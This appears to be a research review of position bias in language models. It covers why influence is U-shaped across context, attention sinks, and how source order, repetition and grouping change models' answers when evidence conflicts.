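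In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) built their theory around that quantity. They proved that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. They also showed that the collapse Wu and colleagues had found inevitable depends on the sum of the shares that the layers take from attention. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence however deep the network is. If it grows without limit, as it does when every layer takes half, the first token ends up with all the influence.

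To test the theory, they measured the actual share in each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used these shares to predict the influence of every input position, then compared the predictions with measured influence, which is how much a small change to a token alters the probability of the model's next word. The mismatch is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the context length. It was 0.62 when the prediction included only attention, 0.60 when it assumed every layer kept half, and 0.09 when it used the measured shares. The predictions for the ALiBi models did not use the content of the text.

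Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested their theory by rescaling the output of attention in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction in which primacy and recency changed in all 24 comparisons. This is causal evidence about influence, whereas a good fit is only correlational. They did not test whether rescaling changes how often a model answers correctly, and they leave the link to retrieval accuracy open.

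### Is the U-shape there before training?

The measured shares came from trained models, so training might have produced the U. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, removed that possibility by studying networks with random weights. In such a network, queries and keys match only by chance, so attention is close to equal over all visible tokens, as in the four-token example. For a long context and H layers without residual connections, the influence at position x, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

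ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

With one layer, this is 1 everywhere. With two layers, it is 4.6 at 1% of the way into the context, 0.7 in the middle and 0.1 at 90%. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury then measured an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on a context of 2,048 tokens. The influence curve was U-shaped, and its ranking of positions almost exactly matched the formula's (rank correlation 0.99). Switching off RoPE made practically no difference, because rotating random queries and keys gives other random queries and keys. This result is consistent with the finding that position encodings matter in trained networks.

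The height of the spike depends on α, the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, which Herasimchyk and colleagues measured. About (1 − α)^H of the last token's influence passes straight through H layers. With 24 layers, that is 8% for α = 0.1 and less than one ten-millionth for α = 0.5. Chowdhury's account of recency therefore works only in networks whose layers pass most of their input on unchanged.

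The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after it, so training did not flatten the curve in this model. Chowdhury suggests that tokens in the middle of the context have little effect on the output, so the training signal that could correct this is weak there too. Influence also peaked sharply at the boundaries between documents in the trained model, but not in the untrained one.

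Chowdhury calls the U-shape a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers but also says that training may be able to overcome it. Results on frontier models support the second statement. GPT-5 found a single sentence at every depth Banerjee and colleagues tried, so any initial unevenness from its architecture did not prevent it from doing the task. The architecture explains why a U-shape is the natural starting point, but results from a 0.5-billion-parameter model provide little evidence of how far a frontier model has moved from it.

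### What happens from layer to layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, seem at first to contradict the theory of Wu and colleagues, who found that depth strengthens primacy. They estimated how much the vector at each position contributes to the next word at each layer of four transformers, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They slid a window of ten words along a text so that the same words appeared at every position. In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if the contributions were even. That share rose with every layer, while the share of the first positions peaked early and then declined.

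However, the two results concern different things. Wu and colleagues ask how much of the original first token has reached the last position by a given layer, while Rahimi and colleagues ask how much the vector still at the first position matters at that layer. As information moves forward through the layers, the vectors it came from matter less, and the prediction uses only the final position's vector. By the second measure, recency must therefore approach 100% in the last layer of any such transformer.

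When Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words, the profiles hardly changed, so the profiles reflect the model rather than the meaning of the text. With windows of 50 words, a dip appeared in the middle. The method attributes a prediction to positions without changing anything inside the model, so this evidence is correlational.

### What training rewards

Researchers have often attributed primacy to the causal mask and recency to the training data and next-word objective, as *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) notes. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested the role of training directly. They trained two GPT-2 models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on memory tasks from psychology.

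Each list had 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items. Models trained on free recall were almost perfect, but they tended to begin with the first item. Models trained on running span did better on items nearer the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained on both tasks together, the recall curves of the GPT-2 models became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it started from either end of the list. Filling in missing parts of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language modelling, gave similar curves.

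The experiment changed the task but kept the architecture the same, so it shows that training demands can cause a U-shape. This finding may not extend to commercial models, whose training data aren't divided into such separate tasks.

Recency is easy to explain in this set-up, because the task required recent items more often. Primacy is harder to explain, since free recall requires every item equally. To test whether reading direction was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right without a causal mask, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, began its recall anywhere in the list and had a flat curve. The researchers conclude that primacy needs both a task that requires the whole list and left-to-right processing. The comparison supports that view, but T5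 and a recurrent network differ in many other ways.

Wu and colleagues also varied the training data of their small networks. When the correct item was always first or last in training, networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle, but this U-shaped pattern did not appear when the training data was unbiased. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), an accessible account of the work, describes the U-shaped result without mentioning that it depended on biased training data, which makes the architecture seem more decisive than it was in those experiments.

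### Attention sinks

A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In many trained transformers, some heads put most of their weight on the first token, even when that token means very little. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even if no visible token is relevant, so the spare weight goes to the first token, the only one that every position can attend to.

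Researchers have learned much about how sinks arise by altering models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments that gave the model a trainable extra slot to absorb spare attention. The sink moved from the first token to the slot. The survey also reports that a sink contributes nearly the same vector to every token, so it acts like a constant added by the layer. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), disrupting any one of the components that produce the sink weakened or removed it, and transplanting the components created a sink at another position.

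Sinks and primacy are different things. The four-token example has primacy without any sink, since every layer spreads its weight evenly. A sink can also attract a great deal of attention without passing on any content. In a typical retrieval prompt, the first token belongs to the instructions or is a formatting marker, so heavy attention to it does not mean that the model makes more use of the first document. Attention can also be uneven across whole documents, a pattern that *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), following earlier work, calls an "attention basin".

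Salvatore and colleagues tested whether sinks matter for recall by disabling the attention layers where they were strongest. Performance dropped on free recall, most of all for the first item, but barely changed on running span. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve. This is causal evidence, but the intervention was crude because disabling a layer removes everything that layer does. Recall also fell across the rest of the list, so the sink layers did more than support the first item. *Mixing Matters* reports only a correlation within one family of transformers, where models with more attention on the initial tokens also showed more primacy. Those models also differed in size, and the researchers completed no valid test of blocking the sinks.

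### Finding a fact by its place in the list

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that a model locates the passage relevant to a question partly by the passage's position in the order. Given "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and a question about Bob, the model's internal state before it answers represents "the second fact" more clearly than it represents Bob.

Zhou showed this by editing the state. Zhou first computed how the vector at the end of the prompt changes, on average, when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second. Adding this average change to the end-of-prompt vector for a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer with the second fact. Across all such switches in lists of four facts, the edit produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random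 edits of the same size almost never did.

In longer lists, the internal markers for later facts lay closer together and were harder to tell apart. Edits towards the first fact worked best and those towards the middle worked worse, though in most lists edits towards the last fact worked slightly better again. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had reported a similar pattern in lists of 20. The model could rely almost entirely on position for the first and last items, but in the middle the position signal became blurred and the model also used other cues, such as the words themselves.

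This is some of the best causal evidence available, because the edits change the answer and not just a measure of influence. It also suggests that errors in the middle may occur because the model looks up a neighbouring fact. But Zhou used short, mostly formulaic lists, and a retrieval system's passages offer many more verbal cues. The markers are also a product of training. Published intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B show that the model first represented the question by the person it named, then switched to order of mention by 42 billion training tokens.

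### Models without attention

If attention causes primacy, a model without it should have none. State-space models such as Mamba offer a test. They read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the new token, hₜ the memory, Aₜ how much of the old memory survives and Bₜ how strongly the new token enters. Each further step multiplies an old token's contribution by another A, usually below 1, so one would expect recency and nothing else.

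*Mixing Matters* compared three models of similar size trained on the same text. The table shows primacy and recency relative to accuracy in the middle, on 800 questions with ten documents each. A value of 0.01 is one percentage point, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Type | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | +0.052 (0.032 to 0.072) | +0.075 (0.054 to 0.097) |
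| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | −0.001 (−0.016 to 0.014) | +0.077 (0.058 to 0.097) |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | −0.018 (−0.034 to −0.003) | +0.105 (0.086 to 0.124) |

The difference in primacy is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be asked. But it is only a correlation with architecture, because the models also differ in depth and position encoding. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, one purely state-space and one with a few attention layers added. The model with attention showed 0.019 more primacy, but the interval (−0.006 to 0.044) includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference.

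Other studies do find primacy in state-space models. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B and a smaller Mamba lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. They traced the advantage at the start to a small set of memory channels whose contents hardly fade. Wiping these channels as the model read the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while wiping the same number of random channels had little effect. The primacy in these models therefore comes from these channels rather than from attention.

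Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained a single-layer state-space model to detect whether a number had appeared in a list. The model was most accurate for numbers at the beginning, a pattern called primacy. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was equally accurate at every position, although Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network had shown strong primacy on free recall. Evidently, models that read left to right can show primacy but don't always do so.

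The task may account for much of the disagreement. Airlangga and Morita used short, artificial items, while *Mixing Matters* used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The prompt also matters. When *Mixing Matters* stated the question both before and after the documents, on a subset of the questions, primacy in a state-space model rose from 0.000 to +0.103, twice what the transformer had shown in the main comparison. A different template cut the transformer's primacy from +0.070 to +0.005. These changes are causal evidence that the prompt affects the curve, but each altered several features of the prompt at once, so we can't tell which one was responsible. The weights and architecture did not change, so a position curve measured with one template may not hold for a system that uses another.

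## When two sources disagree, does the first or the last one win?

Neither the first nor the last source always wins. In the cleanest test, which used health questions, six small models followed the first page about four times as often as the last when order decided the answer. In other experiments the later evidence won, sometimes with models from the same family. Position matters here for a different reason than it does when a model searches for a single fact. Both passages contain an answer, so a model can read both well and still choose based on their order.

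### Two web pages, two answers

The cholesterol question that Qwen3-8B answered both ways comes from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), which collects 920 pairs of ordinary web pages that take opposite sides on whether a treatment works. Each pair comes with a yes-or-no question and an answer backed by scientific evidence. The pages average 2,347 words. There are only 81 questions, and the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs.

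Han and colleagues gave these pairs to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt stated the question before the pages. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, so random sampling could not cause any flips.

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pages | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
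| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

When the correct page came first, the two pages barely improved on the models' prior answers. When it came second, the pages lowered their scores by 11 points, and the models did slightly worse than a program that always answers "no". The models differed even in the better order, where three gained 3 to 6 points from the pages and the other three lost 4 to 6.

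The 11-point loss is a net figure. Reversing the pages changed 18.6% of answers on average. If x is the percentage that went from right to wrong and y the percentage that went from wrong to right, then

x + y = 18.6 and x − y = 11.1,

so x is about 14.9 and y about 3.7. Each page supports one of the two possible answers, which gives these figures a simple meaning. If an answer goes from right to wrong when the correct page moves to second place, the model agreed with the first page both times. If it goes from wrong to right, the model agreed with the last page both times. In the remaining 81.4% of cases, the answer stayed the same.

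The same calculation for each model gives the last two columns below.

| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Answers that flipped | Agreed with the first page both times | Agreed with the last page both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17% | 8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 12% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22% | 3% |
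| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 7% | 5% |

Qwen3-8B's flips went almost entirely one way. Qwen3.5-9B changed one answer in nine, but its flips were split almost evenly between the two directions, and the 2-point difference in its accuracy could be due to chance. For the other five models, Han and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million. Those values are too small, because the test treats the 920 pairs as independent when about eleven pairs share each question. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain most of the imbalances, because they are so large.

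Zhang, Bornet and colleagues had run the same comparison on eight models, with less uniform results. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second. A biomedical Llama model with 1 billion parameters did better with the correct page second (57.3%) than first (51.4%). Meditron3-8B showed no order effect (79.6% and 79.8%), but it lost 7 points in the later study. The two studies used the same pages and nearly the same instructions. Differences in how they formatted the prompts may be enough to explain the change.

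### Does the model's confidence reveal the problem?

When the correct page moved from first to second place, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points, but average confidence, meaning the higher of the probabilities for "yes" and "no", fell by only 1.1 points. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 8.4 to 16.8 points.

Confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right when the incorrect page came first. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time with the correct page first, but 65% of the time with the incorrect page first. Guessing would give 50%. Contradictory pages could also make a model more certain. When Han and colleagues took a prompt with only the incorrect page and put the correct page in front of it, four of the six models became more certain on average. Confidence seems to reflect how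 strongly the model favored one page, rather than whether the pages agreed.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a score for deciding which questions a system should answer and which it should decline. It combines the confidence c with an estimate r of the probability that the answer is confidently wrong:

score = (1 − α)c − αr.

They set α to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. A simple statistical classifier estimates r from the model's confidence signals and from embeddings of the question and pages. It learns from examples in which the model was wrong with confidence above 0.7. The system then answers the questions with the highest scores.

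In the incorrect-first order, with the system set to answer about a quarter of the questions, 94.1% of the answers selected using the new score were correct, compared with 79.7% of those selected by confidence alone. The confidence rule answered 40% of the questions on average, probably because many answers tied at the highest confidence, so this comparison favors the new score. The comparison is fairer for Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods answered about 30% of the questions. Accuracy there was 89.1% with the score and 70.2% with confidence alone.

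The score is harder to use outside the experiment. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, including the one where the incorrect page came first, but in actual use the correct page is not known in advance. The 920 pairs come from only 81 questions, so a random split into training and test examples puts most questions in both sets, and the classifier could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. When the researchers trained it on drops in confidence instead of known errors, it detected errors less well than raw confidence did.

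A yes-or-no format forces a choice, but models also tend to pick one answer without mentioning the conflict when the format is more open. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted two different names for the same post, such as the editor of an invented newspaper, in a collection of news articles and asked models who held the post. With about 1,000 words of context, GPT-5.2 gave only one of the names in all 2,400 trials. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages models from mentioning a conflict. In smaller tests without that instruction, models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. A user who gets one name can't tell that another arrangement of the articles might have produced the other.

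### When later evidence wins

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found that the last source mostly won. They gave seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a generated series of 16 risk readings and a short written summary that pointed the opposite way, then asked whether the next reading would be high or low. One source was always right, and accuracy was generally higher when it came last.

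The effect was strongest when the competing source was a forecast from an outside tool. When the correct observations came first and a wrong forecast followed, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero, although they were almost perfect with the observations alone. Accuracy was much higher when the observations came after the forecast. Two Qwen3 models were among those that had most clearly favoured the first page on the health questions.

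An older result also suggests that models favour the later source. *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired a passage that matched a model's prior answer with one that contradicted it. When the contradicting passage came last, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters kept its prior answer in 56% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers, and the version with 70 billion parameters did so in 39%. The paper concludes that larger models tend to favour later evidence. But the larger model kept its prior answer less often in any order. With the order randomized, its rate was about 11 points lower, so order can explain only about 6 of the 17 points between the two models.

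In more recent models, sometimes the first source wins and sometimes the last. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models evidence in two forms, ordinary text and a set of database facts such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". They made one form wrong, warned the models that the evidence might conflict, and tested both orders on 802 questions. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit to a model that lists both a right and a wrong answer.

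When the database facts were wrong, putting the correct text first raised Qwen3-8B's score by 19.7 points and Open-Mistral-7B's by 9.8, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by 7.7 and GPT-5.1's by 4.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, the direction depended on the scoring, as the same change lowered F1 by 4.7 points but raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.7 points.

### The position of one strong result

Asking a model for probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change its vote. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each prompt contained a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cell, and ten experimental results. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral filler. They placed the strong result first, fourth, seventh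 or tenth and kept the filler in the same order.

Each shift is the difference, in decibans, between the belief when the strong result came first and the average belief when it came later. A deciban is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so adding one deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26. The last column shows what each shift would do to a belief of 50%. The researchers trained Ibis0 from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities.

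| Model | Shift when the strong result comes first (decibans) | 95% interval | A belief of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
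| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

These shifts are small, and the two frontier models show either no clear preference or a slight one for later positions. The test also pairs the strong result with neutral filler rather than an opposing result, so it can't show that GPT-5.6-sol would treat two opposing studies alike in either order. The average also hides some of the pattern, since Ibis0 without reasoning responded as strongly to the result in last place as in first.

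In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve, added more one at a time, and asked for predictions elsewhere on the curve. To see what consistent predictions would look like, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. Its final prediction depends only on the set of points, so it provides a baseline with no order effect.

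The Gaussian process became steadily more certain as consistent points arrived, while the language models' confidence fell and then recovered. The low point came earlier when the most informative points came first than when the least informative ones did. Each consistent point can only rule out curves, so nothing in the data justified the fall. The models' final predictions could also differ between orders of the same points. When Lei and Cooper inserted one contradictory point, predictions recovered least if it came late. The models, mostly of the GPT-4o generation, gave quick answers without written reasoning.

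### Why do the studies disagree?

Model size does not determine whether the first or the last source wins. Su and colleagues found more recency in larger models, but GPT-4o clearly favoured the first page on the health questions. Among the six models in the later health study, the largest, Phi-4, had the strongest primacy. Carletti and colleagues found no steady trend across four sizes of Qwen3.

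Su and colleagues randomized the order of two passages and found that every model kept its prior answer more often than not when one of the passages supported it. This preference can stop an answer from flipping when the order changes, because the model picks the same side both times, but it can't cause flips by itself. It may explain why most health answers stayed the same, and why order had so much influence on Carletti and colleagues' invented risk readings, for which a model has no prior answer.

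The first health page usually won, even though it was thousands of words from the point where the model answered. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested distance directly in conflicts between an image and a written description. Inserting up to 256 meaningless tokens between them strengthened the order effect in five of six combinations of model and question set and weakened it in the other. When a second text replaced the image, the effect of order ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, with no consistent direction.

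The position of the question fits the results better. Both health studies put the question before the documents and mostly found primacy, while Su et al. and Carletti et al. put it after the evidence and found more recency. If the question comes first, the model may form an answer while processing the first document. If it comes last, the model has to attend back to the documents, and position encodings that favour nearby tokens may then help the later source. This is a conjecture, because the studies also differ in their documents, topics and models. It is consistent with the earlier finding in *Mixing Matters* that primacy in a state-space model rose sharply when the question appeared both before and after the documents.

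*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured the first document in all ten conditions tested, but the strength of that preference varied about fivefold with the prompt's wording. Other tests of small open models also find that earlier passages have more influence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that early passages act as an anchor, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) traced 59% of Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the first of four ambiguous passages, even after shuffling them.

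### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Han and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Carletti and colleagues also read the answer from a single token. These two studies found effects in opposite directions, so the single-token format can't determine which source wins, though it may make the effect larger. In Igoe and colleagues' test, written reasoning changed the shift by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This removed most of Qwen3's primacy effect and turned Ibis0's small primacy effect into a small recency effect.

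The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives weaker support. When the database facts were wrong, order changed the F1 scores of the three reasoning models by 3.3 points on average and those of the nine general models by 6.1. But Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B account for most of that difference, and without them the general models average 3.6. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced the order effect from 7.7 points to 4.2 when the database facts were wrong, and from 3.3 to 1.5 when the text was wrong.

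A longer answer alone is not enough to remove order effects. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, an order effect of 33 points remained when an audio model answered freely about speech that conflicted with a text. Order also affects strong reasoning models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other. Several were less confident, and reasoned for longer, when the original came second. In 92% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, it had correctly identified the flaw when it chose the original, yet it picked the flawed copy when the order was reversed.

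## How does the mix of passages change the conclusion?

Adding passages on one side usually moves a model's conclusion towards that side, but the number of passages is a poor measure of how much evidence they hold. Small models have given the same words more weight in four passages than in one. In one case, a single dissenting argument outweighed three on the other side. Irrelevant passages now have little effect on the average accuracy of most leading models, though they still change some answers.

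### Arguments on contested issues

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how nine models respond to arguments about public controversies. They took 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against positions in American debates, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. People wrote all 1,015 arguments, and none of the arguments were aimed at language models.

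Triedman and Shmatikov prompted models to choose between two positions on an issue. Each prompt contained either no arguments or one of three mixes: all on one side, three against one, or equal numbers for each side. They shuffled the arguments and asked each question 15 times in each of six neutral wordings. Five models answered on all 107 issues. Two GPT-4o and two Grok 3 models answered only on ten issues that had divided the other five.

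With no arguments to read, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should come down. With only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. When three arguments supported removal and one opposed it, support was still 93.3%, but when three opposed removal and one supported it, opposition fell to 59.4%. A single dissenting argument therefore lowered support for removal by 7 points and opposition by 38.

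The result was more extreme for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Llama 3.1 405B judged the law harmful in every trial when all the arguments were against it, but in only 6.7% of trials when one argument was in favour and three were against. A model that only counted arguments could not behave this way. Perhaps the model already favoured the law before reading the arguments, and one supporting argument was enough to restore that answer, but the experiment did not test this.

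On average, verdicts moved roughly in proportion to each side's share of the arguments. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved the verdict by more than 50 points, though these were the extremes among many issues. Occasionally, verdicts moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, when given only arguments against banning TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to a ban.

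Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when it had no arguments to read. It refused in 83.3% of trials on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery, and more than 30% on 19 issues. It stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even when each side had the same number. Balanced arguments give no obvious reason to prefer one position, so the model probably treats the request differently when arguments are present. It may handle the question as a reading task instead of a request for its own opinion.

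The wording of the question mattered too. Without arguments, Llama 3.1 8B took the "pro" side 83.3% of the time on six of the twelve issues that divided the models most. We would expect that share, five sixths, if one of the six wordings of each question always reversed the model's answer.

### What the open-mindedness score measures

Triedman and Shmatikov combine these shifts into an open-mindedness score. For each issue, let p₀ be the share of "pro" answers without arguments and p_c the share with mix c. The score is

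100/9 × Σ w_c · |p_c − p₀| · F_c,

where F_c is 1 if the more common verdict changes and 0 if it does not. The weight w_c is 1 for a one-sided mix, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced mix. Two one-sided mixes, two three-to-one mixes and a balanced one give weights that add up to 9. If three "con" arguments against one "pro" cut the "pro" share from 67% to 14%, that mix contributes 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the issue's score. A model's overall score is the average over all issues.

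On the full set, scores ran from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten divisive issues, Grok 3 had the highest score, 10.58, 39.2% above the median. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but no sensible model could come near the top, because to score 100 on an issue it would have to abandon its prior answer even when every argument supported it.

Suppose a model is certain of its prior answer, follows any majority of arguments, and keeps its prior answer when the arguments balance. It scores 33. A model that also follows any majority but starts out evenly split scores only 17, because its answer can't shift as far. The score therefore depends on both how certain a model is of its prior answers and how readily it changes them.

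Triedman and Shmatikov decline to call a high score good or bad. Someone may want the passages to change a model's prior answer if they think that answer is wrong, but not if they agree with it. A high score also means that whoever chooses the passages has more control over the verdict. A low score can come from well-founded prior answers or from ignoring good arguments, and the score does not show which. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the ranking is out of date.

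### When repetition looks like consensus

MillStone varied how many arguments supported each side, but not how much they repeated one another. Athary Naphade's *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* studies repetition with a dataset called GroupQA. It contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from web searches, about nine per question.

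For 200 of the questions, chosen at random, Naphade gave models up to ten passages, all opposing their prior answer. In one condition, each passage came from a different document, and in the other, all were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the answer flipped and the average number of passages it took when it did. The paper calls the second model only "Gemini-2.5-FL", presumably Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

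| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Passages needed, distinct | Passages needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did in all four models. Naphade likens this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly. For Llama-3.1-70B, though, distinct documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two passages, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

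The length of the lists may explain part of this pattern. Each question had an average of only four or five passages per side, whereas a model can write as many paraphrases as needed. The paraphrased lists may therefore have kept growing after the distinct passages ran out. The distinct passages were also not always good evidence. An automatic rating classed three quarters of the collection as weak, and one passage listed as arguing that diamond mining does not help local economies is a bibliography entry. With 200 questions, the smaller gaps in the table could also be partly due to chance, although all four gaps are in the same direction.

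The advantage of repetition shrank when the context already contained one document on each side. It then took more evidence to change the models' answers, and additional paraphrases lost their effect sooner than additional distinct documents. This was consistent only for Llama-3.1-70B, but in smaller models, paraphrases were still stronger than distinct documents in some conditions.

When given all the passages for a question, the four models agreed with the majority 68% to 73% of the time. Much of that agreement existed before the models read the passages. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority on 69% of questions but changed its prior answer on only 12.1%, so its prior answer must have matched the majority on at least 57%. Naphade also reports that evidence shifts the probabilities of larger models less. In the curve fitted to ten models, the average shift falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters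 to 0.12 at 70 billion, but size accounts for less than half of the variation.

### Reasoning, order and explanations in GroupQA

Asking for step-by-step reasoning after the model had already given its first answer changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that such reasoning rarely leads these models to change an answer they have already given. It is weak evidence about reasoning models, which reason before they answer. The average may also hide larger shifts in individual cases, because increases and decreases can cancel.

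Order had a modest effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its prior answer if the document supporting that answer came first. Order effects were larger for most models in the two-page health tests.

Llama-3.1-70B was poor at identifying which document had influenced it most. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one whose absence changed the model's probabilities most, then compared it with the document the model had named as most important. The two matched on 26% of 200 questions. Picking at random from nine documents would match about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough for a user to rely on its explanations.

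The models did better when Naphade asked them about the disagreement itself. They recognized the conflict between documents 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the right side 76.2% of the time.

### One source split into several passages

Paraphrasing changes the words as well as the number of passages. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the words fixed. They presented the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a contested question either as one record or as four records of 40 words. They measured influence as the probability a model gave to that side's answer when choosing between two complete answers.

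The table shows the results for 138 questions with evidence from the web. The first column of figures shows the effect of lengthening one record from 40 words to 160. The second shows the effect of splitting 160 words from one document into four records. The third shows the effect of merging 160 words from four separate web sources into one record.

| Model | 120 more words in one record | One document split into four records | Four sources merged into one record |
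|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.3 points | +25.2 | −24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +15.4 | +24.4 | −31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | +2.9 | +10.3 | −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +18.5 | +25.2 | −26.7 |

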